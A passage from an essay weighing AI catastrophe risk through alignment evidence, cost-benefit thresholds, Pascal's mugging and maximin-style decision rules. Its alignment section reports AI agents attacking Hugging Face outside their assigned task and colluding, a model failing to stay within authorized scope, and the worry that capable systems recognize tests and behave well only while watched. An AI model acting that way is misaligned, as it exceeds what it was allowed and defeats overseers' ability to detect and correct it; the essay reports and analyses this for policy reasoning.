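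Companies can train an AI by trial and error when a computer can check its answers, as it often can in mathematics and programming. This is harder when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when people have to wait years to find out. Choosing a good research direction has both problems. If AI's judgment improves along with its other skills, the forecasts of short timelines could be right. If its judgment lags far behind, AI might for years be able to complete very long programming tasks but not replace the people who decide what to work on.

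Task lengths therefore make it hard to claim that AI isn't improving, but they don't rule out most of the dates that forecasters give. They also don't directly bear on the other half of Ruth's formula, because an AI that can finish a year's work might or might not do what its developers intend.

### How hard does alignment look?

On July 11–13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was outside their assigned task. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. On August 26, METR published an investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

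This incident is evidence that alignment is hard in practice. A leading company hadn't managed to make its agents reliably respect the limits of a task, and it took about a week to work out what they had done. The agents also collaborated, so a developer can't assume that some copies of a system will restrain the others. But breaking into one company during an evaluation falls far short of seizing lasting power, and people discovered and contained the agents. The incident doesn't show what goals a superintelligence would have or whether people could contain one.

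OpenAI later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's newest model still had this problem two months after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests it isn't easy to fix. But OpenAI caught the problem in testing and gave up a valuable release because of it, which is what someone who trusts in oversight would hope for.

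The same tests might not catch a superintelligence. They work when a model misbehaves during testing, but a more capable system might recognize a test and behave well until it was over. Withholding a model from the public also doesn't stop its developer from using it. The Indian Express reported that the models behind the acceleration at Anthropic were unreleased.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low" for Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched in September. A company has an interest in rating its own product well, but outsiders have agreed with Anthropic on a related question. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, though METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning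 threshold.

A low risk rating can mean that a model has good goals, or that it isn't capable enough to do much damage with bad ones. Only the first would be very reassuring about superintelligence. A rating that depends on limited ability will stop applying as models become more capable, even if their goals get no worse.

Anthropic has also used AI systems as automated alignment researchers, which mitigated ten target failures. If this kind of work expands, alignment research could speed up along with the rest of AI research. McAleese's figure of one point a year would then be too pessimistic, and superintelligence in 2029 might not be much more dangerous than superintelligence in 2040.

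But these researchers had particular failures to work on. With a superintelligence, people would also need to find failures that nobody had thought to look for, and to judge whether a fix had removed the problem or only hidden it. That takes the kind of judgment METR found lacking in November, when models couldn't design a useful test. In the case of these researchers, people could still examine the results. If people had to rely on AI researchers whose work they couldn't check, they would first need to know that those researchers were aligned.

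Difficult alignment might also delay superintelligence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes Brendan Halstead's suggestion that alignment could come to hold back automated coding, since an AI that can't be trusted is less useful to its developer. If so, there would tend to be more time to work on alignment in the worlds where it is hardest. This would only help if the failures were visible, because a developer wouldn't slow down for an AI that seemed to be working well.

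Ruth can't get a probability directly from any of these results, but she can ask how much more or less likely each would be if alignment were hard. Suppose her 10% risk of catastrophe given arrival by 2030 comes from a 20% credence that alignment is hard, with a 40% chance of catastrophe, and an 80% credence that it's fairly easy, with a 2.5% chance. If she thinks the Hugging Face attack was three times as likely in the hard case, her credence that alignment is hard rises to about 43%, and her conditional risk rises to about 19%. If she then decides that Anthropic's results were half as likely in the hard case, the risk falls to about 13%.

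Someone else could choose different ratios, and the evidence doesn't settle which are right, because all of it comes from systems that people can still test and switch off. Ruth might reasonably move from 10% to 13%, or to 8%. Karl needs much stronger evidence to justify the hundredfold cut that brought her total down to 0.007%. Even if the 2026 results had convinced Ruth that alignment is fairly easy, her conditional risk would still be 2.5%, and Karl would have to show why it should be 0.1%.

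## When a small probability justifies action

Ruth's estimate could be below 1% or nearly 8%, depending on which evidence she trusts. She needs to narrow that range only if her decision would change within it. A cheap precaution that works well may be worth taking even at the lowest estimate, and an expensive one that barely works may not be worth taking even at the highest.

### The break-even probability

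To get the expected benefit of a safety program, Ruth multiplies the probability of catastrophe by the fraction of that risk the program removes, then by the loss if the catastrophe happens. The program breaks even when this equals its cost, so the lowest probability at which it's worth paying for is:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × fraction of the risk removed)

Suppose the American government is considering a $10 billion program to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 330 million Americans. The government values each life at $10 million, so the loss would be $3.3 quadrillion. The program would remove 1% of the risk, for example by lowering it from 1% to 0.99%. It would break even if the probability of catastrophe without it were $10 billion ÷ ($3.3 quadrillion × 0.01), or about 0.03%.

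At Ruth's 1%, the expected benefit is $330 billion, 33 times the cost. At 0.01%, it's $3.3 billion, which is less than the cost, so the government shouldn't spend the money. On these figures, Ruth needs to know whether her estimate should be 1% or 0.01%, but not whether it should be 1% or 0.5%, because the spending is worthwhile at either.

The answer depends just as heavily on the fraction of the risk removed:

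| Fraction of the risk removed | Break-even probability | Expected benefit if the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | $3.3 trillion |
| 1% | 0.03% | $330 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | $33 billion |
| 0.01% | 3% | $3.3 billion |

In the last row, the program fails even at a 1% probability of catastrophe. Thousands of researchers have estimated that probability in surveys, but a tenfold mistake about the fraction of the risk the program removes matters as much as one about the probability.

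A safety program could even increase the risk, for example by helping companies sell more capable AI sooner. If there's a 60% chance that the program removes 1% of the risk and a 40% chance that it adds 1%, it removes 0.2% of the risk on average, and the break-even probability rises to 0.15%.

The program's effect may also be smallest where the danger is greatest. About half of Ruth's 0.96% came from a pessimistic model that she thinks is probably wrong. If alignment is so hard in that model that $10 billion makes no difference, the program's expected benefit is only about half as large as it looks.

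### What the price of a life leaves out

The $10 million is what economists call the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains that American agencies mostly get their figures from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

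The program costs each American about $30. If the risk is 1%, the program lowers each person's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, which is worth $1,000 to them. If the risk is 0.01%, the reduction is 1 in a million, which is worth $10.

This method only makes sense for small changes in risk. Nobody would agree to die for $10 million, and the $3.3 quadrillion is about a hundred times what the American economy produces in a year, so no one could pay it. The figure also depends on what people can afford, so the same calculation in a poor country would give a much lower value for the same number of lives, even though those lives matter just as much.

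It also treats extinction as 330 million separate deaths. This understates the loss by leaving out people in other countries, everyone who would have been born later, and whatever people built in the hope that it would outlast them. The method also has no obvious way to price a catastrophe in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, since that loss can't be counted as 330 million deaths.

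Finally, a program can pass this test and still be a poor choice, because the government might have a better use for the $10 billion.

### The case that counts only people alive now

Shulman and Thornley apply the same kind of test to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics) with his 5% for full-scale nuclear war and get a total risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% for the next decade.

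They judge that the package would lower the risk this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and work out what that is worth:

1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe would give each American at least a five in nine chance of dying. Lowering its probability by 0.1 points lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
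3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Governments count later benefits for less. If the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade and they discount it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion.

The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test. About 80% of the years of life it saves would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion, so the argument doesn't depend on concern for future generations or people in other countries. Shulman and Thornley used cautious figures throughout. With the figures they consider more reasonable, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

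The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To support it, the paper asks readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that are like ours as far as anyone can tell, and claims that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The paper calls this a low bar, but it amounts to removing about a twentieth of the total risk. Someone who thinks the total is a tenth as large can't simply assume the same 0.1-point reduction. If the package removed a twentieth of that smaller risk, it would be worth about $65 billion and would fail the cost-benefit test on the cautious figures.

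Most of the money would also go to threats other than AI, with around $300 billion for biological threats and at most $10 billion for AI in their breakdown. They argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves just by preventing pandemics like Covid, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If such pandemics come about once a century, cutting the yearly probability from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. There is no similar record of AI disasters, so the $10 billion for AI needs a separate justification.

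On the cautious figures, a $10 billion program is worth funding if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 65,000. If Ruth thinks the AI risk this decade is 0.1%, the program has to remove about 1.5% of that risk, which seems possible. If she thinks it is 0.01%, the program has to remove about 15%, which is a lot to expect from $10 billion.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

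Some precautions mean giving up benefits. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for much faster economic growth.

In one model, a well-meaning planner has two options. She can keep AI from taking over, in which case consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk of extinction. Or she can let AI run the economy, in which case consumption grows by 30% a year, unless the AI is misaligned and kills everyone immediately. She discounts future welfare by 3% a year.

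Her answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner measure the welfare from consumption C as:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

θ measures risk aversion. When θ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When θ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare cannot exceed a fixed ceiling. The planner then gains much less from enormous wealth, while the loss from extinction remains just as large.

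| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest chance of extinction the planner would accept |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner think 1.5 is realistic, so their main result is 0.28%. This is the chance of extinction if AI takes over, so Ruth should compare it with her own conditional estimate, say 10%, rather than her overall 1%.

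But the 0.28% depends on a questionable assumption about current consumption. The model measures consumption in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive, and the published results match a starting point of about 47,000 times that minimum. At that ratio, an American who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. If people today consume 100 times the minimum, the same formula gives about 6%. Ruth's 10% would still be too high, but the change would reverse the answer for someone whose conditional estimate was 3%.

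Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe. Even when θ is 1, she would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. To avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, she would give up about 25%. These sacrifices are less extreme than they sound because the economy grows by 30% a year, so giving up 87.5% would set consumption back by about seven years, and giving up 25% by about one.

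Some researchers conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, based on the value of removing the whole risk of catastrophe. But nobody knows how to remove all of it. Their model doesn't include the fraction of the risk that extra spending would remove, so it can't show how much a government should spend.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a loss by its probability causes trouble when someone can make the loss as large as they like. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), where a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he isn't paid.

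3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is incomparably larger. Even if you are extremely sure the stranger is lying, the expected number of deaths will still be enormous.

Yudkowsky worried about an AI that gives higher probabilities to simpler hypotheses, meaning those with shorter descriptions. The stranger needs only a few more symbols to describe a vastly larger number of victims, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the threat's probability shrinks. An AI that followed this rule might ignore the whole Earth to respond to such threats. Yudkowsky had no solution, but he said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

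Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue between a mugger and Blaise Pascal. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to come back tomorrow with many times what is in it. Pascal sensibly answers that the bigger the promise, the less likely he is to see the money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion.

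Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange. At odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, that promise is worth 100 days on average, so accepting gives Pascal an expected gain of 99 days. He can't find a flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

Pascal arguably goes wrong by accepting the same probability for every promise the mugger could make. But to be safe from the mugger, he would need a probability that falls at least as fast as the promises grow, and it isn't obvious why it should fall that fast.

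### Acting on one in a million

People regularly take precautions against risks far smaller than 1%. A jet engine fails roughly once in every 400,000 hours of flight, and such a failure causes a fatal crash in fewer than one in a million flights. Pilots still practice for engine failure in simulators and, before each takeoff, plan how they would respond to one. Astronomers look for large asteroids even though the chance that one will devastate the Earth this century is around one in a million or lower. Most people consider these precautions sensible and wouldn't call them cases of Pascal's mugging.

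These examples show that a one in a million risk is worth thinking about, but not that every precaution against it is worth taking. Airlines also have records of millions of flights to help them decide which precautions to take. A small probability can also be part of a larger one. If crossing a road without looking adds an 8 in a million chance of injury, doing it once hardly matters, but doing it every day for 50 years adds about a 14% chance of injury.

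Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, proposes the general rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more unlikely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail and recommended a delay. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled the engineers. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven.

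NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure on a shuttle flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger disaster, found that engineers put the chance nearer 1 in 100. The engineers were about right, since two of the shuttle's 135 missions ended in disaster.

For AI, Price suggests a much stricter standard, based on airlines, of about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He regards even this as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk to humanity. He also puts the burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the risk, because wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it.

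Price's rule is a good guide to which risks deserve investigation, because investigating usually takes few resources. It's less helpful for deciding what to do next, because it includes the size of the loss but not how burdensome a precaution is or how well it works. Waiting for a warmer day would have been little trouble for NASA and would have removed nearly all the danger from cold seals. Nobody knows of a precaution for AI that is as easy and dependable.

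Price accepts that his rule could forbid almost anything if someone claimed the disaster would be big enough. He connects this objection with Pascal's mugging, but thinks it doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

### The chance of making a difference

A high p(doom) isn't enough to show that AI safety isn't a Pascal's mugging, though many people give that answer when someone makes the comparison.

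Suppose God will toss a fair coin at the end of time. Everyone goes to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley says he'll make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. When you object that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50%.

Handing over your wallet would still be a mistake, because although the chance of hell is high, the chance that your wallet would prevent it is minuscule. The case for acting depends on the probability that the action averts the catastrophe, which in the break-even formula is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the fraction of it removed. Someone with a p(doom) of 95% who can do nothing to reduce it has less reason to act than Ruth, whose p(doom) is 1% but whose $10 billion program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe.

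Citing a high p(doom) is a good reply to someone who agrees that governments could greatly reduce the risk but thinks it is too remote to bother with. Someone who doubts that anything they do will help also needs a reason to think that, if the risk is high, the action has a decent chance of averting it. This is fairly plausible for the American government, which can pass laws, inspect companies and negotiate treaties, but much less obvious for one person.

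If each dollar given to Ruth's program does as much good as a dollar from the government, a $1,000 gift has a 1 in 100 billion chance of averting the catastrophe. Ten million such gifts could pay for the whole program, so if every donor ignored a chance that small, together they would turn down the 1 in 10,000 chance. The gift's probability of making the difference is tiny because, like a single vote, it is a small part of a larger effort. This distinguishes it from Pascal handing over his wallet, which isn't part of anything that would work if more people joined in.

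The donor has different alternatives from the government, though. Counting everyone alive in the world, the program saves 800,000 lives on average at $12,500 each, which is a bargain for a government that values lives at $10 million. But if the donor could save a life for $5,000 by paying for malaria nets, and she cares only about people alive today, she should buy the nets. The program would be the better choice for her if the risk were above 2.5%, or if the program removed a large enough share of it. The exact probability therefore matters more to her than to the government, which should fund the program at any risk above 0.03%.

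People considering careers in AI safety face a similar question. Some argue that an individual's chance of averting a catastrophe isn't so small, because the outcome is still undecided and most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. This is a reason to think the chance is higher than one in 10 quadrillion, but it doesn't establish how high. Other people with different goals are just as close to those leaders. Some well-meant work will also make a catastrophe more likely, and people in the field disagree about which work that is, so anyone considering such a career has to subtract the chance of causing a catastrophe from the chance of preventing one.

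### Tiny or just made up?

Critics who call worries about AI "Pascalian" often object to changing laws or careers because of arguments that nobody has tested. Pascal's wager tells you to believe in God because the reward could be infinite, and you can follow it without any evidence about whether God exists. These critics think estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe come from the same kind of reasoning, and they would object to an estimate of 10% as much as to one of 1%.

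A tiny probability can meet this standard. If well-tested models showed that a new telescope had a one in a trillion chance of saving humanity from an asteroid, it would make sense to multiply that probability by the stakes as usual. The probability in the mugger case is different because Pascal made it up on the spot, and it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

Ruth's 1% isn't tiny, but it's poorly grounded. The natural remedy is to lower it by starting from a skeptical estimate and moving only as far as the evidence justifies. She has already done some of this, since she gave the gloomy model only 1% of her credence because she doubted it. If she now ignored her total because it's speculative, she would be counting the same doubts twice.

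Suppose an official compares twenty proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe and picks the one that seems to remove the largest fraction of the risk. That proposal probably ranked first partly because someone overestimated its effect, so it will usually remove less risk than the official expects, and the estimate probably needs to be lowered. The problem gets worse as the evidence gets thinner, and evidence about how to prevent an AI catastrophe is very thin.

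This won't satisfy people who think, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that no number of this kind can justify a law. They would need a decision rule that doesn't depend on an agreed probability, such as maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst case.

### Reckless or timid

One simple way to answer the mugger is to ignore any probability below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have more recently defended versions of the idea.

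One difficulty with ignoring probabilities below a threshold is that small probabilities add up. If the threshold were one in a billion, ten million donors would each treat their chance of making a difference as zero, even though together they have a 1 in 10,000 chance. Another difficulty is that tiny changes near the threshold matter far too much. If a wonderful outcome is barely likely enough to count, a tiny fall in its probability makes it count for nothing, however much better the outcome becomes.

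The alternative is to accept what philosophers call fanaticism. On this view, for any guaranteed benefit, a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater one is worth more. Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism, partly because the ways of avoiding it also have strange results, though accepting it may mean having to pay the mugger.

Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* shows why it's hard to find a comfortable position between the two. Suppose you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. This seems like a good trade. He then keeps offering new trades, each multiplying the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, your ticket promises an unimaginably long life but has less than a 1 in 10^21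 chance of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

Making every trade is reckless, but stopping at some point is timid, because you refuse an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. You could instead say that each ticket is better than the one before without the last being better than the first, but then you have to give up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for comparing uncertain prospects has at least one of these three faults.

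Growiec and Prettner's planner has the same problem, since she is timid or reckless depending on the value of θ. When θ is 1.5, welfare has a ceiling, and on their figures she would never accept more than about a 0.36% chance of extinction, however fast the economy grew. When θ is 0.7, she would accept a 99.9% chance of extinction in return for 30% growth.

In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger exploits a reckless theory without claiming any magical powers. He asks Pascal to buy him a pint, relying on plausible claims about how long humanity could last and the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect its future. If 10^30 people might live in the future, a 1 in 10^20 chance of saving them is worth 10 billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today.

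Shulman and Thornley want governments to avoid arguments like this, because a policy based on the enormous value of future generations could demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk. A government might cut pensions and medical care to fund underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to rebuild civilization. Voters wouldn't put up with this, so Shulman and Thornley want governments to go no further than ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports.

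Ruth's 1% p(doom) doesn't raise this problem by itself. Her $10 billion program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and it passes when she counts only Americans alive today. A theory timid enough to rule it out would also rule out much ordinary safety engineering. But if a project passes only when she adds 10^30 future people and a 1 in 10^20 chance of helping them, she has to choose between recklessness and timidity, even if her p(doom) is 50%.

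## Choosing when no probability is agreed

A minister has to set policy on advanced AI, but his advisers disagree about how dangerous it is. Ruth puts the chance of catastrophe between 0.1% and 5%, Karl puts it far lower, and a third adviser refuses to give a number. The minister can't wait for them to agree, because companies will keep developing AI.

The table uses invented numbers to score the results of his three options. A score of 0 stands for a world that gives up advanced AI and comes to no harm. "AI is dangerous" means that catastrophe follows if companies proceed as they like. "AI is safe" covers everything else, including the possibility that nobody manages to build superintelligence.

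| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 |
| Proceed cautiously | 80 | −60 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

If his advisers agreed on a probability of danger, p, the minister could compare expected values. Proceeding is worth 100 − 1,100p, and proceeding cautiously is worth 80 − 140p. He should proceed if p is below about 2.1%, proceed cautiously if it is between 2.1% and about 57%, and stop if it is higher. Karl's estimate favors proceeding. No probability in Ruth's range favors stopping, but some are below 2.1% and others are above it, so she can't tell him whether to proceed or proceed cautiously.

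### Maximin and minimax regret

Under maximin, the minister chooses the option with the least bad worst case. The worst results here are −1,000, −60 and 0, so he stops. He would still stop if the benefits of safe AI were a thousand times greater, because only each option's worst result counts.

Minimax regret accounts for missed benefits. Regret is the gap between the result a decision-maker gets and the best result he could have got if he had known which scenario he was in. He chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

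| | Regret if AI is safe | Regret if AI is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Proceed cautiously | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Stop | 100 | 0 | 100 |

He now chooses caution. One drawback of this rule is that his choice can depend on options he rejects. Suppose an official adds a fourth option, dismantling existing AI systems, which scores −100 if AI is safe and 50 if it's dangerous. Its largest regret is 200, so he won't choose it. But it raises the best score in the second column from 0 to 50. The largest regret from caution rises to 110, while the largest regret from stopping stays at 100. The minister would now choose stopping, even though the scores for caution and stopping haven't changed.

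### Using a range of probabilities

Neither rule uses Ruth's range. She may not know whether the right probability is 0.1% or 5%, but she is confident it isn't 60%.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out a rule for people in her position in 1989. Roh and Ye (2015), in *Market Making with Model Uncertainty*, explain how it works. The decision-maker calculates the expected value of an option under every probability she considers reasonable, and keeps only the lowest answer. She does this for each option and then chooses the one whose lowest answer is highest:

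value of an option = lowest expected value across all the probabilities in the range

Across Ruth's range, proceeding and caution are both worth least at 5%, where proceeding is worth 45 and caution is worth 73. Stopping is worth 0 at any probability. The minister chooses caution because its lowest value is the highest of the three.

Many people treat bets as this rule describes. Suppose someone gives the untested coin from earlier a 45% to 55% chance of landing heads. She values a ticket that pays $100 on heads at $45, and a ticket that pays $100 on tails at $45 too. But she'd pay $100 for the pair, because one of them will pay out however the coin lands. She couldn't arrive at these prices from a single probability of heads. Svetlova and van Elst describe Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work on a similar pattern, in which many people prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones.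 Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that if a person's preferences satisfy six conditions, she chooses as if she had a set of probabilities in mind and judged each option by whichever of them is worst for that option.

Their theorem doesn't determine which probabilities belong in the set. One can start with a best guess and include everything close enough to it, but somebody has to decide how close is close enough. If Ruth starts from 1% and allows that the true figure could be twice as high, the minister should proceed, but if she allows that it could be three times as high, he should be cautious. The bottom of her range doesn't affect the choice, because proceeding and caution both do worst at the top.

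This gives pessimists a lot of influence. When Ruth averaged over her models of AI, she could include a pessimistic one and give it only 1% of her credence. The minister can't give a probability a small weight, because it is either in the range or out of it. If one adviser persuades him to stretch the range to 60%, he'll stop. If he has no idea what the probability is and stretches the range from 0% to 100%, he is back to maximin.

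The minister could instead prefer one option to another only if it's better at every probability in the range. On Ruth's range, proceeding and caution both beat stopping at every probability, but neither beats the other throughout, so he can rule out only stopping. The economist Truman Bewley suggested that people in this position stay with what they're already doing unless an alternative is better at every probability. The minister's choice would then depend on the policy already in place. He would let companies continue if they were already proceeding freely, but keep precautions if he had already imposed them.

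### Testing a policy against many futures

Lempert, whose definition of deep uncertainty came up earlier, helped develop a method called robust decision making. Analysts usually try to agree on probabilities and then look for the best policy. In robust decision making, they start with a policy and use a computer to see how it would do in many plausible futures. They find the futures in which it does badly, change the policy, and test it again. They want a policy that does reasonably well in most of these futures compared with the alternatives, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

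Caution looks like such a policy, because it comes within 20 points of the best result if AI is safe and within 60 if AI is dangerous. A good analyst would next look for cases where caution fails, such as when the precautions don't work. The −60 assumes that they prevent 94% of the damage. If they prevent only a tenth of it, the result is −900.

Caution is then no longer a sensible compromise. If the minister compares expected values, he should proceed when the probability of danger is below about 9% and stop when it's higher, and caution is never the best choice. He should proceed under the worst-case rule with Ruth's range, but stop under minimax regret. Caution could be the best choice under all three rules earlier only because the table was based on the assumption that precautions work very well.

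The minister could try to fix this weakness by paying for tests that show early on whether the precautions are working, and committing himself to stopping if they aren't. If the tests cost 5 points and catch nine in ten failures, the revised policy is worth 75 if AI is safe and an average of −95 if it's dangerous. It is again the best choice under the worst-case rule and, narrowly, under minimax regret.

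The 90% is another guess, and the calculations ignore false alarms. Robust decision making still requires judgment, because people have to choose which futures to test and decide what counts as doing reasonably well. But it gives the minister a specific question to investigate, which is whether his tests would catch a failure. Answering that now matters more to him than knowing whether p is 1% or 3%.

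### When stopping is dangerous too

The table also assumes that stopping has no terrible consequences. But people might die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure, an engineered pandemic might spread that AI could have helped to contain, or a less careful developer in another country might build superintelligence first. The minister can add a column for these possibilities.

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | Stopping is dangerous |
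|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Proceed cautiously | 80 | −60 | 80 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

The worst result of stopping is now as bad as that of proceeding, so under maximin the minister should be cautious. But he can't be sure about the 80 in the last column. If the threat is a pandemic, careful developers might still produce the necessary AI in time, but if it's a rival developer, any delay might let the rival win, and the 80 should be −1,000.

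In that case, all three options have a worst result of −1,000, so maximin gives no answer. The minister could break the tie by judging one catastrophe slightly worse than another, say −1,001 instead of −1,000, but that tiny difference would then determine the policy, regardless of how likely either catastrophe is. Under minimax regret, he would now let companies proceed, because the largest regret is 1,000 for proceeding and 1,100 for each of the other two options.

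Uncertainty about the harms of precaution can matter as much as uncertainty about its benefits. Let q be the probability that holding back in any way leads to catastrophe. The minister should then prefer caution to proceeding only if p is above 2.1% + 1.125q. If q is 1%, the cutoff rises to 3.2%. If q is 3%, it rises to about 5.5%, and he should prefer proceeding to caution for every value of p in Ruth's range. His advisers could therefore give him bad advice if they study p but ignore q.

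Some reasons for the third column are weaker than others, though. Many people would die if cures were found later, but the delay wouldn't be an existential catastrophe unless it permanently ruined humanity's prospects. The argument about a careless rival works only if superintelligence can be extremely dangerous, at least if handled carelessly. Karl can't consistently tell the minister both that AI is almost certainly harmless and that he must hurry because a rival's AI could kill everyone.

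Sarma and colleagues explain why people tend to overlook the harms of precaution. If a dangerous system causes a disaster, everyone can see that the government failed to prepare. The harms of premature rules are spread out and come later. Such rules can favor large companies over small ones and hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. A government that considers only the visible harms could justify almost any amount of spending on safety.

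Adding a third column doesn't complete the table, because there may be outcomes nobody has imagined. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) deals with this by adding a leftover state for everything unlisted. The safer option is better if the weight on the leftover state, multiplied by how much worse the riskier option could do there, is greater than the riskier option's advantage in the listed states. In the minister's original table, if p is 1%, proceeding scores about 10 points higher than caution. If proceeding would score 1,000 points lower than caution in the leftover state, a weight of about 1% on that state cancels the advantage.

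This argument for precaution depends on people understanding the safe option well and on most surprises being unpleasant. It works better for a new food additive than for AI, because we already know what life is like without the additive. Nobody knows what the next century would be like without advanced AI, and some of its surprises could be good.

### Sunstein on when to use maximin

People arguing about worst cases often appeal to the precautionary principle. Its milder forms allow governments to act without waiting for proof of harm. Stronger forms require them to act against any serious threat unless someone proves it harmless. But if nobody can rule out that stopping AI would also cause a catastrophe, these stronger forms forbid stopping as well as proceeding.

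In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) argues that maximin is generally a bad rule for regulators because it is likely to make people worse off, but he describes four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already support removing the worst case, either because it is fairly likely or because it is so bad that even a low probability is enough. In the third, extremely bad outcomes are more probable than usual. A regulator who can estimate how likely and how bad the outcomes are doesn't really need maximin. The rule becomes important in the fourth situation, where she can list the outcomes but can't give them probabilities.

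Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, builds his case for that situation on three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls:

1. The person choosing can't assign reliable probabilities.
2. She cares little about what she could gain beyond what maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could have results that she can hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle. In his example, with option A you either get $100 or are shot, and with option B you either get $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, it's foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

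The minister's third adviser, who refuses to give a number, might say that the first condition holds for AI. The third clearly holds, and the second depends on which options he compares. If he chooses caution over proceeding, he gives up 20 points to avoid a possible −1,000, much as in Gardiner's example. If he chooses stopping over caution, he gives up 80 points to avoid a possible −60, which is not like that example. So although stopping is the maximin choice, Rawls's conditions support caution better than stopping.

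Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, which excludes Pascal's mugger. But calling a threat realistic involves a rough judgment about its probability. Someone who is sure that an AI catastrophe is likely enough to count therefore has some idea of how likely it is, even if she says she has none.

### Objections to maximin

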